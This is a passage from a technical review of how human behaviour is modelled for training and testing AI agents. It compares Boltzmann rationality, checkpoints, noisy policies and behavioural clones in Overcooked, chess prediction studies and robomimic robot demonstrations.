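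The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. Coordination Ring is a loop, so they block each other unless they walk in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one cook can only pass ingredients across a counter and the other can only cook and serve. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different equipment. In Counter Circuit, the cooks work fastest by passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

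Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, have beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's mistake can only help such a program, but a teammate's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program was relying on the teammate to play well.

Pairs of online workers produced 76 usable recordings, between 12 and 17 per kitchen, each about three minutes long. The researchers discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone, so the recordings leave out the weakest play. They then split each kitchen's data in half and used behavioural cloning to train a model of human play on each half. One model served as a training partner for new agents and the other as a "human proxy" to test them. The models sometimes got stuck, so the researchers injected a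 little noise into them too, making them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

Agents that had practised with the training clone did much better with the proxy than self-play agents did. With 60 real people, the advantage was smaller but still significant. The researchers had first removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. None of the usual stand-ins tests its partner like this. With those 41 games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

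The human players also lacked some of the self-play agents' fixed habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, while people used both. During a game, people also learned to work around an agent's peculiarities, which a cloned policy cannot do.

### Why the Boltzmann model ignores the past

Laidlaw and Dragan used these recordings to test whether Boltzmann rationality describes people. In the version they tested, the probability of a whole run $\tau$ depends on its discounted return:

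$$p_{\text{BR}}(\tau)\propto\exp\left\{\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\right\}.$$

A single policy, which they call $\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}$, produces this distribution, so the same probability can be written as a product of separate steps:

$$p_{\text{BR}}(\tau)=p(s_1)\;\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_1\mid s_1)\;p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\;\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_2\mid s_2)\cdots$$

To predict the next action, an observer divides the probability of everything up to and including that action by the probability of everything before it. All the earlier factors appear in both and cancel, which leaves

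$$p_{\text{BR}}(a_t\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},s_t)=\pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The past actions have dropped out, however often the person has repeated a mistake in this state.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, assumes that a person chooses a whole policy and then sticks to it. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, then

$$p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi)\propto\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}.$$

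Better policies are more likely at the outset, but each action is evidence about which policy the person follows. If $h_t$ stands for all the earlier states and actions, the prediction averages over the policies in proportion to how plausible they still are:

$$p_{\text{BPD}}(a_t\mid h_t,s_t)=\int\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p_{\text{BPD}}(\pi\mid h_t)\,d\pi.$$

The commuter who takes the slower route A four days running shows the difference. Suppose there are only two routes, B is worth 1 more per day than A, and beta is 1.5. The ordinary Boltzmann model then gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.5})$, or 18 per cent, every day.

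For the policy distribution, suppose the commuter can have only two policies, taking A nine days in ten or taking B nine days in ten. Over a five-day week, the second policy earns 4 more on average, so it starts out $e^{1.5\times4}$, or about 403, times as likely as the first. Each day on route A multiplies the odds of the first policy by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Four such days multiply them by 6,561, so the first policy ends up about 16 times as likely as the second.

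| Day, after taking A on every earlier day | Boltzmann model: chance of A | Policy distribution: chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% |
| 4 | 18% | 61% |
| 5 | 18% | 85% |

Overcooked has infinitely many possible policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network took the current state and 1,000 random numbers as input, and each draw of the numbers gave a different policy. Training favoured policies that earned a high return and differed from one another. The starting assumptions also favoured policies that nearly always repeated the same action in the same state, so consistency was built in before the model had data on any player. They then recorded games from 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the history so far. Training required knowledge of the reward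 but no human recordings.

### Predicting the next move

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their predictions on human play in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. They scored each model by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual action. The self-play agent and the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a clone trained on other human games.

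They also give an example from each kitchen in which a player returned to the same state several times and made the same poor choice. The policy distribution adapted to the choice, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different action. This is direct evidence that human errors can be correlated, although three selected examples don't show how common this is.

The researchers qualify the comparison with random guessing in an appendix. Most of the recorded human actions are "stay", meaning the player did nothing. This is partly because the game runs at almost seven steps per second, so someone who presses three keys a second is recorded as staying put more than half the time.

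Pauses can dominate the score. With six possible actions, random guessing has a cross-entropy of $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. If a player stays put in 60 per cent of steps and a model always gives staying a probability of 5 per cent, those steps alone contribute $0.6\times\ln 20$, or about 1.80. The model would then score worse than guessing even if it predicted every other move perfectly.

When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the pauses, the Boltzmann model predicted people better, but the clone and the policy distribution still did better than it did. The comparison also used only one beta, 10, the noisiest setting at which the planner still scored much above zero. Testing other betas might have found a better one, since a beta of zero already matches random guessing. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the Boltzmann model predicts deliberate moves less well than a model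 that allows for habits, and that it fails badly on pauses.

The researchers also tried a distribution over random policies that used no information about the reward. It seemed to do about as well as the policy distribution, but its predictions became poor once they removed the pauses, so tracking the players' habits was not enough without knowing their goal.

### A cloned partner for the collaboration test

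Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents to cooperate with each human model. Agents trained with the Boltzmann model tended to do poorly, and those trained with the policy distribution did consistently better. On some layouts, such as Forced Coordination, agents trained with a clone of human play still did best.

This test used a model trained to imitate recorded human play in place of real people. Laidlaw and Dragan justify this by noting that performance with such a proxy had matched performance with real people fairly well in the earlier study. But Carroll and colleagues had also found that the differences between agents were smaller with real people, and suspected this was because people adapt.

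Like the clone in the Lunar Lander study, this one averages over the players' individual habits. If half the players prefer to walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone that considers only the current state will choose between the directions at random, so an agent gains little from tracking its past choices. This may explain why Laidlaw and Dragan's agents did about equally well with and without a memory of the partner's earlier actions, though they suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. In either case, the better teamwork probably didn't come from recognising individual habits.

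### From a known reward to an unknown one

The researchers knew the reward in Overcooked because the game awards points for soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

A learner can identify the correct reward even if it fits the behavior badly, as long as the alternatives fit worse, so "can't" is too strong. If every candidate reward predicts pauses equally badly, the pauses don't affect the comparison. They become a problem when a wrong reward explains them better. A Boltzmann learner that can choose any reward could interpret hundreds of idle steps as a preference for standing still. The argument is therefore a good reason for concern, but the researchers left the effect on reward inference to future work.

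Later work by the same lead author relies partly on human data. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a Minecraft-like game without telling it the design. They warn that human models based only on reinforcement learning or planning can differ significantly from real behaviour. Their best human models combined planning with imitation of recorded play, and the resulting assistant significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed.

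### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for using checkpoints in place of people. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, begins by training 32 agents separately in self-play. The agents differ only in their random starting values, but they can settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. The researchers save each agent at three points: before training, when it earns about half its final reward, and when it is fully trained.

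These 96 copies, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{96}$, no longer learn. A new agent practises with them in random order and learns the policy with the best average team return:

$$\pi_{\text{FCP}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}J(\pi,\pi_i).$$

This agent has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game.

The earlier copies turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of dishes delivered per game in tests with artificial partners.

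| Test partner | All three copies | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents at mixed stages | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last two rows favour Fictitious Co-Play because it had practised with similar partners, but it hadn't practised with the human clone. The range of partners' skill made a large difference in a separate test. The new agent delivered 8.4 dishes with the human clone after practising with 12 copies taken from only four self-play agents, compared with 4.7 after practising with 32 fully trained partners. Varying the design of the partners' networks also helped when earlier copies were missing, which suggests that checkpoints are useful because they add variety rather than because they reproduce the stages of human learning.

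Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents trained in different ways. After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents per dish, and the average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 dishes per game for each human-agent pair.

The next table compares Fictitious Co-Play with the alternatives. Each t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so it measures how clear the advantage was, not how large. In population play, 32 agents learn by playing with one another.

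| Alternative partner | Advantage in dishes delivered, t | Advantage in preference, t | p for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 12.3 | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
| Population-play agent | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| Agent trained with a human clone | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.047 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without earlier copies | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

Every difference in deliveries had a p-value below 0.001. Participants' preference over the agent trained with a human clone was only just significant, and in two of the kitchens they sometimes preferred other partners.

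The comparison also used little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used half the data to train one partner model to imitate human play. Their result shows that 96 varied artificial partners can prepare an agent better than one imitator trained on so few games. It doesn't show that human recordings are useless, and the researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

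### Useful practice with an unlikely partner

Laidlaw and Dragan tested whether a model predicts people, while Strouse and colleagues tested whether practising with a set of partners prepares an agent to work with people. A model that predicts people poorly can still be a useful practice partner.

Suppose each person always walks round the Coordination Ring layout in the same direction, and a training pool is split evenly between clockwise and anticlockwise walkers. The pool's average behaviour then predicts a particular person's first turn no better than a coin toss. But an agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can see which way the person turns and go the same way. The agent needs a suitable response to each direction, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often people choose each one.

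The same is true of pauses. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved, and self-play agents seldom encounter such partners in training. Untrained copies often make no useful progress either, so an agent that practises with them learns to go round a partner who is in the way. An untrained network may stand in a doorway because its outputs are arbitrary, while a person may stand there deciding what to do next. Walking round is the right response to both, but the reason for the pause matters to an observer trying to infer what the person wants.

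This explanation implies that agents need practice in a wide range of situations more than they need realistic partners. Carroll and colleagues had considered that possibility for their own results and thought it unlikely, but they suggested testing it by training one agent to play in arbitrary kitchens.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the explanation by training agents only with copies of themselves but starting their games from more varied situations, taken from games between separately trained agents. The average score with an unfamiliar agent rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners was still 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, though Gessler and colleagues describe it as nearly closed. A lack of varied practice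 therefore explains a large part of the problem but not all of it. The study didn't test the agents with people.

Gessler and colleagues also designed six kitchens in which a cook may have to work out the recipe from a partner's behaviour. In these kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged between 1 and 46 points with unfamiliar partners, while self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 with copies of themselves. The researchers used a relatively small pool of training partners and say a larger one might have helped. Still, success in the original game may depend partly on the cooks needing little communication.

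### Human studies from 2023 to 2026

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 25 people in Coordination Ring and found that they followed several conventions. The researchers attribute their agent's success both to learning several human-like conventions and to coping when a partner departed from them. This supports using varied partners, but also suggests that some resemblance to people helps.

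Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained an agent in self-play on a vast range of automatically generated kitchens, without a pool of partners. They then tested it with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though those agents had trained with checkpoints as partners in those exact kitchens.

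The highest score in the same study came from E3T, a method that trains with a noisy partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes the partner as a copy of the learning agent with random actions mixed in, which amounts to epsilon-greedy noise applied to a partner instead of a demonstrator. Injected noise can help prepare an agent for people even though people don't make random mistakes. But E3T also learns to predict its partner's next action, so the noise may not fully explain its score. Participants rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as better partners, even though E3T scored higher.

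Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in varied kitchens with a pool of early, middle and late checkpoints. In games with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained on varied kitchens alone. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But the study did not include E3T, and the new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, so the human results don't show how much the checkpoints contributed.

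This study also compares checkpoints with human skill, which is rare. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, then applied it to games with people. On average, the players it labelled as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked. The labels matched experience only loosely, and the classifier had to give every player one of the three, so the result doesn't show that a human beginner plays like an early checkpoint. The agent also predicted the movements of weaker human players less accurately, which suggests that stand-ins trained by self-play fit beginners worst.

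In a smaller study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that practising with varied, suboptimal partners improved teamwork. Together, these studies show that varied artificial partners can prepare agents to work with people, but not that the partners need to be checkpoints.

### Learning and liking tomatoes

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people scored higher over successive games as they developed shared strategies. A pool of checkpoints can include several levels of skill, but each checkpoint stays at one level, so the agent never practises with a partner that improves.

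A person may also want something that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions in a kitchen where onion soup earns points more efficiently than tomato soup. Agents trained on the game's reward learn to make onion soup, so a pool of fully trained agents may include different ways of making it but none that favors tomato soup. When a Fictitious Co-Play agent played with a person who wanted to make tomato soup, it spoiled the person's plan.

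## Chess: weakened engines compared with human players

The first tests of human models in Overcooked relied on 76 recorded games, whereas people have played over a billion chess games on one website, Lichess. The site records each position, the move the player chose and the time left on the clock. Every player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Chess engines play much better than any person and can estimate how much each move worsened the player's position. Researchers can therefore give a weak program and a weak person the same position and check whether they choose the same move.

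### Shallow search and early checkpoints

Weakened chess engines were common long before researchers used them, because people like to have a chance of winning. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such engines also play like weaker people, using two engines weakened in different ways.

Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with rules that human experts wrote. The researchers limited how far ahead it could look, using depths from 1 to 15. Leela starts with random moves and trains a neural network by playing against itself. For Leela, they used eight training checkpoints from different stages. These checkpoints are rated on their own scale, so ratings such as 1000 or 3200 aren't comparable with human ones.

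They also built nine models called Maia. These use the same kind of network as Leela, but each learned to predict human moves from 12 million games between players in one rating range. Maia doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse.

The test used nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. The researchers left out each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. A model's score was the share of positions in which it chose the same move as the player.

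| Model | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

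Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. At depth 15, the match rate was 5 percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. Even for predicting weak players, one of the strongest versions of Stockfish would work best.

Leela's accuracy in predicting human moves hardly changed with the player's rating. Its weakest versions were slightly more accurate for weaker players, as a good model of a novice should be, but a stronger version predicted those players' moves much better. Leela 2700 matched about 40 per cent of the moves of players rated 1100, compared with about 26 per cent for Leela 1000.

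Each Maia model predicted moves most accurately for players near the rating it had trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46 per cent, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equalled the highest accuracy that any Leela version reached in any rating group.

### Why an early checkpoint is a poor beginner

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the same move. Maia 1100, a model of weak human players, agreed with the superhuman Leela 3200 in 57 per cent of positions, but with Leela 1000, which had barely begun to learn, in only 32 per cent.

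Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agreed 65 per cent of the time, while Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 agreed only 28 per cent of the time. Weak and strong people apparently make the same choice in most positions. Leela's play changes almost completely as it trains, because it starts from random moves. Its early versions probably haven't learned things that human beginners pick up in their first few games, such as recapturing after losing a piece.

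The Maia figures make people look more alike than they are, because each model gives the most common choice among thousands of players, which hides individual mistakes. Leela's ratings have no human equivalent, so the test doesn't show which version is as strong as a person rated 1100. Even so, the checkpoints are poor models of beginners, since no version matched more than 46 per cent of moves in any group.

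Weakening Leela made it much worse at predicting human moves in the 2020 test but made little difference in a later one. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 and found average accuracies of 44.5, 43.6 and 44.0 per cent. Leela 2200 never got above 37.1 per cent in the 2020 test, so the labels may not refer to the same networks. All three versions predicted strong players better than weak ones. On players rated up to 1600, the weakest version matched 40.5 per cent of moves and the strongest 40.0 per cent, while the Maia-2 model matched 51.7 per cent. Neither test supports using an early version as a stand-in for a human beginner, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use checkpoints as imperfect demonstrators, as T-REX did.

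The types of move differ too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves that Maia and Leela recommended when they played as a team against Stockfish. Maia showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for. It favoured captures and checks and castled more often, as chess clubs teach beginners to do. But it did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people are thought to overlook them.

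### How predictable people are

Newer models predict human moves better, but progress has been gradual. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which processes the whole game so far, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with the earlier models on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games.

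| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Accuracy rose by only 5.5 points in six years. *Amadeus* (2026), a project on modelling individual players, starts from Maia-3.

These scores should not be compared with 100 per cent. Suppose players of a certain rating choose among three moves in some position with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best possible guess is right half the time. A perfect stand-in, which chose each move as often as the players do, would match a given player with probability

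$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38.$$

A model that always plays the most common move would score higher on move accuracy than one that varies its moves, but it would behave less like a person. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing the variability in human play. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) therefore also reports the average probability that a model assigns to the move the person played.

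Human-like chess models underpredict serious mistakes, as Tarun Kumar S (2026) notes in *Otter*, because any particular blunder is rare and a sensible move is usually the safer guess. A model used as an imperfect demonstrator should therefore draw moves from its probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Allie played this way against people online. It performed at a rating of 1134 against opponents rated 1100, but at only about 2136 against opponents rated 2500, and it needed some search to reach their level.

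Monroe and colleagues believe that accuracy in predicting weaker players' moves is approaching a ceiling of around 50 per cent, because these players' choices are simple but inconsistent. Larger networks improved prediction much more for strong players. This gives some support to modelling weak players with noise, since part of their play appears random even with the best predictor available.

Players rated below 1100 do not choose their moves uniformly at random. Otter's five most likely moves included the move they actually played 86 per cent of the time. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so a player choosing uniformly at random would play one of those five only about one time in six.

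### Where people blunder

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained separate networks to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that reduce the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Their best network reached 67.7 per cent accuracy from the position alone. Adding the players' ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation raised this to 71.7 per cent.

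For positions that had come up more than ten times, mostly early or late in the game, a network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players who faced the position had blundered. Blunders evidently cluster in particular positions. But what counts as a blunder depends on an engine's estimates, which can be wrong.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoided this problem by studying endgames with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these positions by working backwards from the end of the game, so a table lists the result of each one under perfect play. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The study covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by tournament players.

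The researchers measured a position's danger by its blunder potential, $q=b/n$, where $b$ of the $n$ legal moves are blunders. They then tested how well different kinds of information predicted the amateurs' blunders, again using a set of cases in which half were blunders.

| Information given to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
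| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of these together | 75% |

Adding skill and time to a predictor that already had the position's difficulty did not improve its accuracy. An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the amateurs' blunder rate by more than a 600-point drop in rating did. With even a 400-point advantage, a player can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point.

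A player's skill affects the chance of a blunder in a given position, but the position itself matters much more. The researchers took 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders and predicted, for each one, which players would blunder. The predictions were 62 per cent accurate using ratings, 54 per cent using time left, and 63 per cent using both.

### An epsilon-greedy player with the same average loss

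A blunder rate that depends on the position doesn't by itself rule out epsilon-greedy noise. If a perfect player makes a random move with probability $\epsilon$, and that move is a blunder with probability $q$, the overall blunder rate is $\epsilon q$, which also rises with the position's danger, $q$, but linearly.

The human rate follows a curve. Anderson and colleagues found that it roughly fits a player who is $c$ times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder:

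$$P(\text{blunder})=\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b}=\frac{q}{c-(c-1)q}.$$

The best value of $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players.

Suppose a third of the positions have a blunder potential of 0.1, a third have 0.5 and a third have 0.9, and every blunder turns a win into a draw. The amateur formula gives an average blunder rate of 14.8 per cent. An epsilon-greedy player has the same average when epsilon is 0.297.

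| Blunder potential | Amateur, from the fitted curve | Epsilon-greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 26.7% |

Both players lose the same number of points on average, but the epsilon-greedy player blunders four times as often as the amateur in the safest positions. The amateur makes 84 per cent of their blunders in the most dangerous positions, compared with 60 per cent for the epsilon-greedy player.

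The contrast is greater when the right move is obvious. In a position with 30 legal moves where only recapturing a queen preserves the win, the epsilon-greedy player misses the recapture 29 per cent of the time. A person who has played for a few weeks would hardly ever miss it. Blunder potential doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on how many moves are wrong, not on how tempting they are.

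Boltzmann choice fits the average curve better. If every blunder loses the same amount of value $\Delta$, a Boltzmann player picks each safe move $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as often as each blunder. This is the formula above with $c=e^{\beta\Delta}$, so $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.7 for the amateurs and about 4.6 for the tournament players.

However, the formula assigns the same risk to all positions with the same numbers of safe moves and blunders. When Anderson and colleagues compared positions that matched in both numbers, they could still predict blunders with an average accuracy of 71 per cent. If half the cases were blunders, as in their main test, the blunders of an epsilon-greedy player or this simple Boltzmann player could not be predicted with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

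Most of the extra accuracy came from looking at the opponent's possible replies. When a position had only one safe move, people blundered more if the opponent could easily go wrong in reply. A likely reason is that a mistake is harder to notice when its punishment is hard to find. People blundered less under the same condition when a position had only one blunder, and the researchers did not explain why.

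In ordinary middlegame positions too, an engine's evaluation leaves out much of what makes a position difficult for people. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measured how many viable alternatives a player faces along the best line of play. Most non-experts struggled when there were many, especially in fairly even positions. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that positions an engine rates as equal can still produce lopsided results between people. A Boltzmann demonstrator that uses the engine's values would not reflect these differences in difficulty.

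### When stronger players do worse

Anderson and colleagues found several common endgame positions in which rating made little difference to how often players blundered, and several in which stronger players blundered more, though one would expect them to blunder less in most such positions. In the examples where stronger players blundered more, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could not have been a long-term strategy.

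Turning down the noise can't reproduce this reversal, because a lower epsilon or a higher beta in the formula above reduces the blunder rate in every position. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions, though the study didn't test that explanation. Its examples come from the most frequent positions, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

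A fixed noise level also leaves out the effect of time pressure. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate stayed fairly flat until about ten seconds remained, then rose sharply. Yet people who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they thought longer when they were unsure. The time people spend on a move is quite predictable. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the thinking times that Allie predicted and the times people took.

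### Habits and earlier moves

Earlier moves help predict what a human chess player will do next, even though the current position contains nearly everything needed to choose the best move. Monroe and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent by giving it the previous seven positions. Most of the gain came from predicting weaker players' moves, and going back 31 positions brought no further improvement.

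Tarun Kumar S reports a larger effect for Otter. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 52.9 per cent, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2 per cent. He concludes that ignoring the past is the main weakness of models that use only the current position. That seems too strong, because Otter without history scored well below the published figure for Maia-2, which doesn't use history either. Otter's network may have depended more on history. The two figures also come from different test sets.

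Individual players also have lasting habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapted a model to particular players and improved its predictions by more than 1.9 points using only 20 games from each.

None of this directly measures whether one mistake predicts another. Earlier moves may reveal a plan, a favourite opening or what the opponent has just threatened, and the accuracy figures combine good moves with bad ones. *Ailed* (2026) describes a chess engine with correlated errors built in. The engine plays more erratically after losing material and so tends to lose more, a pattern players call "tilt". The paper states that nobody has checked this pattern against real players, so the engine is another invented demonstrator.

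### What chess leaves out

Chess data contain almost no errors of execution. A player picks one move from a short list and, except for an occasional slip of the mouse, the piece goes where the player intended. Someone steering a robot arm, by contrast, can choose the right movement and still carry it out badly.

The goal is also known in advance. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses the standard reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This lets researchers call a move a mistake, but it is a simplification. A player may choose an objectively worse move to set the opponent a harder problem, or because there is no time to find a better one.

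The experiments also measured how well models predict moves and mistakes, not whether a learner could recover a reward from them. As in Overcooked, a poor match with human moves does not necessarily lead to a wrong reward. A learner that only had to decide whether players were trying to win or lose would probably be right whether it learned from an early version of Leela, an epsilon-greedy player or a person. If it had to infer how much players value a bishop relative to a knight, the differences between these players' mistakes could matter a great deal.

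## Machine and human data on the same robot tasks

Someone steering a robot arm has to carry out each movement as well as choose it, unlike a chess player, who only has to choose a move. The operator sends a new command many times a second through a joystick, a glove or a phone. The recording mixes bad choices with clumsy execution, along with pauses and detours that may not be mistakes.

Researchers have compared human and machine demonstrators most directly in robot manipulation, where they can train the same learning methods on recordings of both doing the same task. Engineers would like to know whether the method that does best on machine-made recordings will also do best on recordings of people.

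### One simulated arm, thirteen checkpoints and six people

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public benchmark called robomimic. Two of its simulated tasks come with both machine and human demonstrations. In Lift, a robot arm picks up a small cube, and in Can, it moves a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one.

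For the machine data, the researchers trained an agent with SAC and saved a copy every 600,000 steps, which gave five checkpoints for Lift and 13 for Can. Each checkpoint produced 300 runs of exactly 150 steps. Most of the checkpoints never succeeded, while the last few succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark has no checkpoints for its three harder tasks, which people could do but the agent could not learn even after a lot of tuning.

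The human operators steered the same simulated arm with smartphones while watching a video stream. For the first dataset, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The second dataset contains 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators. Two of the six were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced. One of the experienced operators had also recorded the first dataset.

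Mandlekar and colleagues trained six methods on each dataset. Plain behavioural cloning predicts an action from the current observation alone, and BC-RNN adds a memory of recent observations. HBC chooses a short-term subgoal and then acts to reach it. The other three use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without practising the task but uses the recorded rewards, here 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

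One of these three, BCQ, generates a batch of actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$ that resemble those in the data and takes the one with the highest estimated value:

$$a=\arg\max_{a_i}Q(s,a_i).$$

CQL instead lowers its value estimates for actions that the data does not support. IRIS adds a value estimate to HBC to choose between subgoals.

The table gives success rates on Can. Each figure is the best rate a policy reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs.

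| Method | Checkpoints | One skilled operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 64.7% | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| BC-RNN | 68.7% | 100% | 100% |
| HBC | 40.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| IRIS | 48.0% | 100% | 92.7% |
| BCQ | 75.3% | 88.7% | 62.7% |
| CQL | 1.3% | 38.0% | 22.0% |

BCQ ranked first on the checkpoint data, where it beat plain cloning by 11 points, and fifth on the data from six operators, where it scored 23 points below plain cloning. Both differences are much larger than the variation between training runs.

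Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is excellent on flawed machine data and much worse on flawed human data. This conclusion fits the results better for BCQ than for CQL or IRIS. On the Can checkpoints, CQL did worse than it did on either human dataset, and IRIS did worse than plain cloning.

The evidence for the reversal also comes mainly from one task, Can. On Lift, BCQ again beat cloning on checkpoint data, by 91.3 to 65.3 per cent, but nearly every method reached 100 per cent on human data, so the methods could not be meaningfully ranked. When the researchers replaced exact object positions with camera images, the pattern on Can was the same but weaker. BCQ led cloning by 65.3 to 60.7 per cent on checkpoint data and trailed it by 77.3 to 85.3 per cent on data from the six operators.

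### Choosing by value did worse than choosing at random

IRIS and HBC differ only in the value estimate, so comparing them shows its effect. On checkpoint data, the estimate raised success from 47.3 to 96.0 per cent on Lift and from 40.7 to 48.0 per cent on Can. On data from six human operators, it made almost no difference on Can and lowered success from 60.7 to 52.7 per cent on Square, where the arm must fit a square nut over a rod.

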